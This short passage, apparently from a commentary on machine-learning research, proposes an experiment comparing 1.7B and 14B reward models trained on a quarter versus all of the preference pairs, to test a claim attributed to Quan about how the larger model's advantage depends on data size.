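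The missing comparison would be fairly easy to run because Raychev and colleagues have released their training code. Researchers would train a 1.7B and a 14B reward model on a quarter of the preference pairs, and another of each size on all the pairs. They would then train a policy with each of the four reward models and have human readers compare the policies. If Quan is right, the 14B model's advantage should be clearly smaller with a quarter of the pairs.
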